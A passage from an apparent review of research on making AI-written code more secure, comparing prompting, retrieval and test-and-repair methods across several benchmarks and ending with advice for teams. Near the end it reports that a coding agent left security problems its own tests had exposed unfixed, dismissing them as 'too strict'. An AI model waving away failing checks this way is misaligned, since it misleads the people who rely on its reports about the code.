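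The simple search and its security instruction account for 10.2 points of SecGent's 19.9-point gain over the plain prompt. SecGent's joint success was about 69.7% before any repairs, so better retrieval and a more careful prompt add about 7.8 points. Tests and repairs add the remaining 1.9. Al Mamun and Uddin didn't test the security instruction by itself on these models, so some of the first 10.2 points may come from the instruction rather than the retrieved entries.

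Some of SecGent's benefit does not depend on finding the benchmark's official weakness. On the 13 tasks where it missed that weakness, 64.6% of its programs passed the security tests, compared with 47.7% for the plain prompt. Entries for related weaknesses, the rest of the prompt and the repairs may all have helped.

The main source of the gain also differs for a stronger model. On the open models, about 13 of the 20 points came from fewer programs that worked but were insecure, and the rest came from more programs that worked. With Sonnet, only 2.8 of the 10.9 points came from fewer programs of this insecure kind, because they made up 3.5% of its plain-prompt programs to begin with. The other 8.1 points came from more programs that worked.

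Most of that functional improvement appeared before any repairs. The share of Sonnet's programs that worked was 84.7% with the plain prompt, 89.6% with the simple search and 90.6% with SecGent's first drafts. Perhaps the text about hostile input led to code that handles errors more carefully, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### SecGent against a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can plan, write and run a program, which makes it a better baseline than a single prompt. Al Mamun and Uddin ran it with Sonnet 5.5 on the 48 tasks they had set aside for the prompt-tuning experiment, with five separate sessions per task.

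| Method | Works | Secure | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, told to check that the code works | 94.2% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Claude Code, also told to make it secure | 88.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% |
| SecGent | 93.3% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

With the first prompt, the agent wrote insecure code for six tasks in all five sessions, even though it could run its code. The generic security instruction made more programs secure but stopped others from working, for a net gain of about 3 programs out of 240. SecGent produced about 13 more successful programs than the better Claude Code setup.

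This is good evidence that task-specific guidance and tests can help a capable agent, but the test is small. The 48 tasks come from only 13 underlying problems, repeated in different languages, so a few problems could account for all 13 programs.

However, SecGent's lead does not depend on one language. On the same 48 tasks, it ranked first or second in 19 of the 20 combinations of open model and language. With Sonnet, it came last in JavaScript, but only because it failed one of five attempts at a single task.

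### BRACE against a generic security prompt

Xu and colleagues tested BRACE on CWEval too. Their scores aren't comparable with SecGent's because they used different models and required only one success in ten attempts per task. But they included a generic security prompt for every model.

| Code model | Plain prompt | Generic security prompt | CodeGuarder | RESCUE | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
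| Gemma 3 4B | 30.3% | 30.3% | 27.7% | 31.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.5% | 48.7% | 38.7% | 47.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.7% | 57.1% | 53.8% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 52.9% | 68.9% | 63.9% | 69.7% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.5% | 79.0% | 78.2% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 71.4% | 87.4% | 86.6% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Average | 49.7% | 61.9% | 58.1% | 64.7% | 69.6% |

On average, BRACE outperformed the plain prompt by 19.9 points, but the generic security prompt alone accounted for 12.2 of those points. Naming the likely weaknesses added the other 7.7.

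The gain averaged 7.7 points but varied widely between models. BRACE beat the generic prompt by 8 to 13 points on the four weaker models, but by only four tasks on Gemma 4 31B and two on Qwen3.6 27B. One possible reason for Gemma's small gain is that it was also the selector, so it received only its own predictions and MITRE's text.

With Gemma 4 31B, RESCUE solved five more tasks than BRACE. The two methods produced equally secure code, but the model passed the functional tests on fewer tasks with BRACE's prompt.

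Xu and colleagues also tested BRACE on the six commercial models. A generic security prompt had already made these models' CyberNative code much safer, bringing their average safe code rate to 84.3%. BRACE raised the average to 95.4% and beat the generic prompt in all 18 combinations of model and language. The margin ranged from 2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 to almost 39 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both in Python. These rates don't measure how many of the programs worked.

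On HumanEval's ordinary Python tasks, four open models wrote working programs 79.7% of the time on average without BRACE and 79.9% with it. A 5.5-point gain for Qwen3 8B roughly offset the smallest model's loss. With a larger set of tests for the same tasks, the average was slightly lower with BRACE than with the plain prompt. A team could therefore probably leave BRACE on for everyday tasks, at least with models larger than the smallest one tested.

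### SecAwareCoder and its threat modelling

Wang and colleagues compared SecAwareCoder with a plain prompt, a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step, and AutoSafeCoder, the earlier system that uses a reviewer and a fuzzer. Each method generated one program for each of CodeSecEval's 255 tasks.

| Code model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | AutoSafeCoder | SecAwareCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
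| GPT-5 | 22.36% | 23.92% | 9.28% | 28.63% |
| Qwen-Coder-Plus | 12.94% | 11.76% | 7.45% | 18.82% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.69% | 5.49% | 5.49% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.91% | 3.53% | 1.96% | 6.27% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 1.57% | 1.56% | 1.65% | 2.74% |

SecAwareCoder had the highest joint success with every model. Its lead over the best alternative was about 12 tasks for GPT-5 and 15 for Qwen-Coder-Plus, but only 3 for DeepSeek-Chat. Scores were low partly because the benchmark has rules about which exceptions a program must raise.

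SecAwareCoder's comparison did not include a generic security prompt, which is a large omission. In BRACE's CWEval test, such a prompt achieved more than half of the total gain, so it might have narrowed SecAwareCoder's lead too.

The best evidence of what the task-specific part contributes comes from removing the threat modelling while keeping the tests and repairs. GPT-5's joint success fell by 2.83 points, or about seven tasks, but the system still beat step-by-step reasoning by 1.9 points. Qwen-Coder-Plus lost 3.5 points, or about nine tasks. For both models, the tests and repairs contributed much more than the threat modelling.

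On the 115 tasks adapted from an older collection, however, Qwen-Coder-Plus did slightly worse on security with threat modelling, passing all the security tests for about 10 tasks, compared with 13 without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that these prompts already hint at the danger because they include imports and part of the code. More programs worked with threat modelling, so the full system still had more joint successes, about six tasks compared with two. Differences this small could easily change in a second run.

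The problem is more serious for DeepSeek-Chat. On the 140 new tasks, 56.4% of its programs worked with step-by-step reasoning, but only 26.4% with SecAwareCoder. Its joint success rate with SecAwareCoder was 7.9%, slightly below the 9.3% with step-by-step reasoning. Some models may not be able to manage a long procedure of plans, hypotheses and repairs.

SecAwareCoder's advantage was much larger when the model had to repair an insecure function. GPT-5's joint success rose from 5.5% with a plain prompt to 25.5% with SecAwareCoder. But the model had only one attempt with the plain prompt, whereas SecAwareCoder could test its changes and try again. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 20-point gain a simple test-and-repair loop would have achieved.

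### When retrieved examples make code worse

Lin and colleagues found no sign that their method, CodeGuarder, breaks programs when they tested it with four models in coding tools that already look up sample code. On HumanEval and MBPP, another set of basic Python tasks, all four models produced slightly more working programs on the first attempt. The share of programs in which Meta's detector found no flaw rose from 60.8% to 73.1%. The rise was similar when an attacker had planted vulnerable samples, from 50.6% to 66.5% in the harder of two scenarios.

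The results on CWEval are much worse. In Al Mamun and Uddin's test, CodeGuarder made the open models' programs more secure but broke so many of them that average joint success barely changed. With Sonnet 5.5, joint success fell by 11.6 points. In Xu and colleagues' test, CodeGuarder beat the plain prompt but did worse than the generic security prompt, which needs no collection of examples.

The difference may lie in the tasks. Most HumanEval and MBPP tasks involve numbers, lists or strings, so a security check has little to restrict. CWEval's tasks involve file paths, web addresses and database queries, where an overly strict check can reject valid input. If so, BRACE's good result on HumanEval is only weak evidence that its warnings are harmless in security-sensitive code. On CWEval, at least one program worked for an average of 78.9% of tasks with BRACE and 80.8% with the generic prompt.

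How a system prepares its examples matters a great deal. Shi and Zhang found that on CodeGuard+, RESCUE raised average joint success across six models by 6.3 points over a plain prompt but lowered the share of working programs by 2.7 points. They then gave three of the models raw vulnerability records instead of RESCUE's summaries and shortened code.

| Code model | Plain prompt | Raw records | RESCUE |
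|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59.7% | 55.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% | 45.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 51.2% | 53.9% | 64.8% |

Two of the three models did better with no security help than with the raw records. The models may have copied irrelevant parts of the long original code samples.

Examples that match the weakness seem to help. In a breakdown for five models, RESCUE's average gain was 8.7 points on weakness types in its collection and 3.9 points on the others. The smaller gain could come from advice that applies to many weaknesses, or simply from mentioning security in the prompt. Shi and Zhang didn't compare RESCUE with a generic security prompt. Xu and colleagues did so on CWEval, and RESCUE's average lead was only 2.8 points.

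SEEK's evaluation has the same gap. Gadey and colleagues report that SEEK raised joint success by 4.5 to 12.8 points over a plain prompt for five models, while the share of working programs fell by 0.2 to 6.0 points. They also report 85.2% joint success on 23 tasks whose weakness types have no examples in SEEK's collection, and present this as evidence that SEEK generalises. However, they give no plain-prompt score for those tasks, so the result may reflect easy tasks.

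### Running costs

Xu and colleagues timed four open models as they wrote ten programs for each CWEval task. The times in the table are relative to the generic security prompt and include any search or extra model calls, but not the grading.

| Method | Time relative to the generic security prompt |
|---|---|
| CodeGuarder | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| BRACE, with stored predictions | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
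| BRACE, with new predictions | 2.0 to 2.2 times |
| RESCUE | 2.8 to 3.6 times |

RESCUE is slow because it generates an extra draft and explanation. BRACE's selector took about 6.5 seconds per task. In this test, ten programs shared each prediction, which makes the delay easy to overlook, but a developer who wants one function has to wait for the whole prediction.

SEEK took about 22 seconds on a typical task with one model and 32 with another. Writing the final code took less than half of that time, and planning and checking took most of the rest.

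Al Mamun and Uddin give no times or prices for SecGent. It makes six to nine model calls per program, compared with one for a plain prompt and up to six for the AutoGen setup.

With Sonnet, SecGent improved on the plain prompt by 10.9 points and AutoGen by 6.7. A team that already has a model review its code should therefore expect SecGent to add about 4 successes per 100 programs.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SecAwareCoder adds delay and expense, but they didn't measure either. They describe it as a research framework that isn't ready for production.

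### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

SecGent improved Sonnet 5.5's result by 10.9 percentage points over the plain prompt, compared with 11.6 to 27.2 points for the open models. But Sonnet also had the fewest failures to fix, and SecGent eliminated 58% of them, a slightly larger share than for any open model. SecGent's benefit therefore doesn't seem to disappear with a better code model.

BRACE's results are less encouraging, since its lead over the generic prompt on CWEval averaged 10.3 points for the four weaker models but 2.5 for the two stronger ones. A stronger selector might restore some of the lead for the stronger models, but Xu and colleagues didn't try one. On CyberNative, however, BRACE's average lead over the three languages was larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro (19.5 points) than for the lighter V4 Flash (12.7), because V4 Pro responded less well to the generic prompt. SecAwareCoder's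 largest gains came with its two best-performing models, perhaps because weaker models can't make good use of the test results.

Switching to a better model can help more than any of these methods. Sonnet with a plain prompt had a joint success rate of 81.2% on CWEval, higher than SecGent's with any of the four open models. Qwen3.6 27B solved more tasks with a generic security prompt than any of the other five open models did with BRACE. A team that can choose its model should probably compare models first, then test whether task-specific guidance improves the best one.

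CWEval may soon be too easy to measure how much task-specific methods help. SecGent and Sonnet produced at least one working and secure program for 94.1% of its tasks in five attempts. With a plain prompt, 3.5% of Sonnet's programs worked but were insecure, far below the 13% to 28% that Santos de Moura and colleagues found for the newest flagship models on a different set of tasks. CWEval's short, well-specified functions may therefore understate how much security help strong models still need.

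## Whole applications and coding agents

Some weaknesses don't show up in a single function. In Django, a Python web framework, the function `verify_password` compares a typed password with the stored one. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent write this function from a description. The agent's version passed the functional tests, but it returned immediately if an account had no usable password. A login attempt with a nonexistent username takes longer, so an attacker who times the replies can work out which usernames are real. The flaw depends on how the function and the rest of the login code behave together, so a selector that reads only a description of the function is unlikely to predict it.

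Whole projects also have access rules, stored secrets and design decisions that a short task description rarely covers. There is less evidence on whether task-specific methods work at this scale than there is for single functions, and the gains are smaller.

### Agents on 450 tasks from real vulnerabilities

The broadest test of coding agents on this kind of work is the Last Secure Code Benchmark, or LSCBench. Wu and colleagues started with 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 from the public CVE register and 35 that security experts recreated from flaws in their own companies' Java code. They turned each vulnerability into three tasks, in which the agent fills in missing functions (a median of 94 lines), writes whole missing files (480 lines), or rebuilds a larger part of the project (2,480 lines).

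The specifications describe what the code must do without mentioning security. A language model drafted them without seeing the official repair. A second agent and five experts then compared the drafts with the repair and removed anything that revealed the defence or required the flaw.

The hidden security tests attack the running program. To catch tests that only checked the code for certain words, the researchers pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't change how it runs. They dropped any task whose security tests then passed.

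Six agents attempted every task once. Wu and colleagues later reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Agent's model | Works | Joint success | Joint success with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
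| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | Not tested |

Without the reminder, 72% to 82% of the working code was vulnerable, depending on the model. A developer who accepted the code once it worked would usually have shipped the vulnerability.

The reminder helped three of the four models a great deal, with almost no loss of working code. It is a demanding baseline for task-specific methods, because a selector would have to beat 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol rather than 25%. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether naming the likely weaknesses would help further.

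Size alone doesn't seem to make these tasks hard to secure. All six models wrote working code less often on the largest tasks than on the smallest, but joint success rose for three of them and fell for the other three. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 20.0% to 30.7%, and DeepSeek from 22.7% to 16.0%. Wu and colleagues describe the trend as flat or rising for every model, which doesn't fit their numbers for DeepSeek. They suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the flawed original, while one that designs a whole module can choose its own checks.

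One of the failures looks like a good case for a selector. Kimi K3 had to write a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive of YAML files, a common text format for settings. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, but it never tested a hostile archive. It loaded the files with the YAML library's default parser, which creates any kind of object a file names, and all four of the benchmark's attacks succeeded. The service was specified to read uploaded YAML, so a selector could plausibly have predicted unsafe loading of stored data (CWE-502) and turned it into the test that Kimi left out.

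### Rules that nobody wrote down

Joint success varied much more between kinds of weakness than between models.

| Kind of weakness | Vulnerabilities | Joint success, all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| File paths and uploads | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
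| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues think agents secure code mostly as a by-product of writing it carefully. For example, a loop that stops when its list is empty is ordinary good programming, and it also prevents a memory error. Preventing the weaknesses at the bottom of the table requires a decision about who may do what, which the specification doesn't contain.

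This explains a lot, but not the result for code injection, where a program runs text from a user as code. Agents avoided it in only 4.9% of attempts, far less often than they got access control right, even though the defence against it doesn't usually depend on company policy. The two lowest rates also come from only 15 vulnerabilities.

One information exposure task comes from syft, a tool that lists a piece of software's components. The agent had to restore a group of settings that included the password for a signing key. Under the specification, these settings appear in the tool's reports, but the labels that control whether each one is printed were left unspecified. All six agents copied the labels used for neighbouring settings, so the password appeared in a report that users often publish. Claude Fable 5 checked that the new settings appeared in the report and considered this correct.

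One server-side request forgery (SSRF) task comes from LocalAI, a program that serves AI models. LocalAI fetches files from addresses that users supply, and an address beginning with `file://` makes the server read its own disk. The official fix limits these reads to the models folder. All six agents wrote code that would read any file, including the system's list of user accounts.

Wu and colleagues treat both as policies that can't be inferred from the code, but the cases differ. Almost all developers would agree that a password shouldn't appear in a published report. A selector that detected the password field and the report could predict information exposure (CWE-200), and a generated test could search the report for the password. For LocalAI, a selector could predict SSRF and suggest a test that requests the account list, but the people who run the server decide which folders it may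 read.

Access rules are often entirely of this kind. Suppose a wholesaler and a phone company each ask for a page that displays an invoice when given its number. Any employee of the wholesaler may open any invoice, but the phone company's customers may open only their own. As with the missing base folder in the directory-listing task, a selector that reads only the request can't determine which rule applies. The phone company needs an ownership check to keep customers from opening each other's invoices, but the same check would lock out the wholesaler's accountants.

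A selector can flag missing authorisation (CWE-862) as a risk and raise the question of who should be able to see an invoice. An agent with access to the whole project can also check how similar pages handle permissions. That helps if those pages are right, but in syft the surrounding code led every agent to print the password.

### BRACE on complete web applications

*BaxBench* (2025) is a natural test for BRACE because the model has to write a complete application. The benchmark describes 28 small web services, such as a calculator or a forum, and asks for each one in 14 web frameworks across six programming languages. The descriptions specify the requests each service must handle. Functional tests send each generated service ordinary requests, and separate exploits attack it.

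Xu and colleagues ran BRACE on the Python, JavaScript and Go tasks with Gemma 4 31B, generating one application per task. The task counts below follow from the number of frameworks in each language, and the percentages are joint success rates.

| Language | Tasks | Plain prompt | Generic security prompt | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 112 | 36.6% | 42.0% | 43.8% |
| JavaScript | 112 | 34.8% | 34.8% | 35.7% |
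| Go | 84 | 28.6% | 34.5% | 48.8% |
| All | 308 | 33.8% | 37.3% | 42.2% |

In this run, BRACE produced 15 more successful applications than the generic prompt, 12 of them in Go. In Python and JavaScript together, it produced three more out of 224, which could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that Go programs may need fewer structural changes to become secure, but they didn't test this. The overall gain is therefore weak evidence that BRACE would help with applications in languages other than Go.

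The share of applications that worked fell from 65.9% with the plain prompt to 64.6% with the generic one and 62.0% with BRACE. Among working applications, the share with a vulnerability fell from nearly half to just under a third. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it is not enough reason to put an application online.

The true share of vulnerable applications may be higher, because BaxBench counts an application as secure if its particular exploits fail. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to write new tests and exploits for the same services. These matched or outdid the experts' versions and lowered the upper limit on the share of applications that could be secure. The paper also introduced 40 new services, on which recent models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, showed the same general pattern as earlier models had on BaxBench. Even the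 best of them struggled with the hardest services.

AutoBaxBuilder also automatically tries each exploit on a vulnerable and a secure version of the service, a check that SecGent lacks. The language model makes one version by altering the other from a written description of the weakness, without seeing the exploit. Each new service costs less than $4 and takes up to two hours, which is too slow for a single function but practical for an application that a team will maintain for years.

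### Naming the true weaknesses

BRACE has to predict which weaknesses matter. Two benchmarks include tests in which the model was told which ones matter, and the results give some idea of how much a perfect selector could help.

BaxBench compares a generic security reminder with a prompt that gives specific instructions for avoiding all of a service's known vulnerabilities. It calls the second prompt unrealistic, since developers rarely have this information in advance. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with both prompts on 351 tasks, first as a plain model and then inside OpenHands, a framework that lets the model run and revise its code. For the plain model, the share of solutions that were both correct and secure was 34.5% with the generic reminder and 35.4% with the specific instructions. Inside OpenHands, it rose from 35.1% to 39.0%.

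Zhao and colleagues tried something similar on SusVibes, the benchmark that includes the Django task. It has 186 feature requests for existing Python projects, which average 236,000 lines of code. A human programmer had once written each feature with a vulnerability. They used SWE-agent, an open research tool, running Claude 4 Sonnet. Its ordinary prompt already included a generic security reminder.

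In one version of the experiment, the agent first chose the relevant weaknesses from a list of all 79 types in the benchmark. In another, the researchers told it the right type. The table shows how each set of hints changed the results compared with a generic reminder, in percentage points.

| Test | Who named the weaknesses | Change in working code | Change in joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, Gemma 4 31B | BRACE | −2.6 | +4.9 |
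| BaxBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Researchers | −4.5 | +0.9 |
| BaxBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an agent | Researchers | −1.8 | +3.9 |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet as an agent | The agent | −7.0 | +2.7 |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet as an agent | Researchers | −1.6 | +3.3 |

Every row shows the same trade. Joint success goes up a little, and some code stops working.

The SusVibes result looks discouraging for selectors, partly because the agent was a poor selector. It chose an average of 7.2 weakness types per task, while the benchmark's labels gave 1.1, so only about one choice in ten was right. It still missed at least a third of the true types. The irrelevant warnings may well explain why so much code stopped working. BRACE names only a few weaknesses, which should reduce the risk of breaking code this way.

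But better choices wouldn't have helped much. The agent solved 28 of the 186 tasks when given the right choices, compared with 27 when it chose for itself and 22 with only the generic reminder. Zhao and colleagues suggest that choosing made the agent reason more carefully about the risks in that particular project, which may have made up for its wrong choices.

These gains are also close to the noise in the benchmark, so a single run can't establish that a gain of 2.7 or 3.3 points is real. The security company Endor Labs runs a leaderboard, *Agent Security League*, that uses an extended version of SusVibes. In one test, agents attempted the same 20 tasks ten times, and joint success had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points across runs. Endor Labs recommends treating scores on the full benchmark as uncertain by two to three points.

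The table doesn't show that BRACE's guesses are better than the true weaknesses, because the models and the wording of the advice differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an older model that did worse whenever the prompt mentioned security. The generic reminder alone cut its share of working BaxBench applications by 8.1 points, whereas on LSCBench a reminder barely changed how much of newer models' code worked. A more direct test, which is still missing, would give Gemma 4 31B the true weaknesses on BaxBench and measure how far it gets beyond 42.2%.

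The results suggest that choosing the right CWE entry matters less for a whole application than for a single function. In the directory-listing task, the name "command injection" points to the one line that could be vulnerable. In a large project, the agent still has to find every place where the weakness could arise, work out what the defence should allow, and avoid breaking the code that depends on it. SecAwareCoder's hypotheses, which attach each weakness to a step of the program, might work better on whole applications than a bare name, but Wang and colleagues tested them only on single functions.

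### Project-level threat models from AI laboratories

A threat model of the whole project could supply some of the missing context. OpenAI offers one in Codex Security, a tool for finding vulnerabilities that it released as a research preview in March 2026. Anthropic had introduced a competing tool, Claude Code Security, two weeks earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Codex Security first reads a project's code and drafts a threat model. According to OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, a useful one covers where untrusted input enters, trust boundaries, assumptions about who is logged in, sensitive data and privileged actions, and the parts the team wants reviewed first. It can be short; OpenAI's example is four sentences about a service that accepts file uploads and changes customers' billing details.

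This is much the same analysis that SecAwareCoder's Analyzer does for a single task, but Codex Security uses it to review existing code. It searches the project for vulnerabilities, using the threat model as context, and tries to reproduce the likely ones in an isolated environment. It then proposes repairs for the team to review. It also checks each later commit, which is a saved set of edits.

For access rules, the most useful feature is the team's ability to edit the threat model. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* advises users to correct the model after the initial findings so that it matches their architecture, trust boundaries and business context. This is essential because a draft based on code describes what the program does now. If any logged-in user can open any invoice, the code can't show whether the company intended that.

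OpenAI's published results are encouraging but incomplete. *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that early internal use of the tool uncovered an SSRF flaw and a critical authentication flaw affecting the separation between customers. Agents in LSCBench almost never avoided SSRF, so a model may find it easier to spot such a flaw in a review than to avoid it while writing code. The tool's findings in open-source projects such as GnuTLS have also led to 14 CVE entries, which is good evidence that at least some of the findings are real.

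The larger numbers are harder to interpret. During 30 days of the trial, the tool scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. OpenAI says false positives fell by more than half over the trial, but it doesn't give the rate before or after, or estimate how many flaws the tool missed. It also doesn't compare reviews with and without the threat model, so the figures don't show how much the threat model contributes.

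### What a team should do

The cheapest improvement is to write the access rules down before an agent starts work. For the phone company, they might read:

> Customers may read only their own invoices. Support staff may read any invoice but may not change one. No page or report may show a full card number.

These rules belong in the specification and the project's standing instructions, and they should also become tests. One test logs in as a customer, requests another customer's invoice and checks that the response contains nothing from it. A second test requests the customer's own invoice and checks that it still opens. Together they detect both a missing access check and one that blocks everybody, whether or not a selector predicted the weakness.

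A selector is still useful for finding gaps in those rules. For a new feature, the team can ask it to list the decisions that the specification leaves open, such as which folders the server may read or who may download a report. A person should make those decisions. If the agent makes them, its guess can end up in both the code and the tests, and the tests will then pass even if the guess is wrong.

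The team should repeat the analysis whenever the design changes in a way that matters for security, typically by adding a new kind of user, a new way for outside data to get in, or a new place for stored data to go. If the phone company later lets customers share an invoice by link, the rule that customers may read only their own invoices no longer determines who may open it. Any predictions BRACE stored before that change would not cover the new risk.

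The choice of web framework also deserves thought. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build the same web application with the security defaults left open, then ran 33 attacks on the results. They concluded that the headline scores mostly reflected the framework. Their study covered only 12 sessions, but BaxBench also showed large differences between frameworks. OpenAI's o1 wrote fewer working applications in less popular frameworks, and a larger share of those that worked were vulnerable.

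A second model can do a preliminary review. Between them, the six agents on LSCBench solved 198 of the 450 tasks and failed the other 252, while the best agent alone solved 113. A real reviewer would get fewer than 198 right, because it would have to pick the right answer for each task without hindsight.

People should therefore still review any change that affects permissions, secrets or requests to other machines. They should also see the warnings that an agent dismissed. The security experts who read failed attempts in Wu and colleagues' study found that Kimi K3's own tests had sometimes exposed a security problem, which Kimi then left unfixed on the grounds that "the test is too strict".
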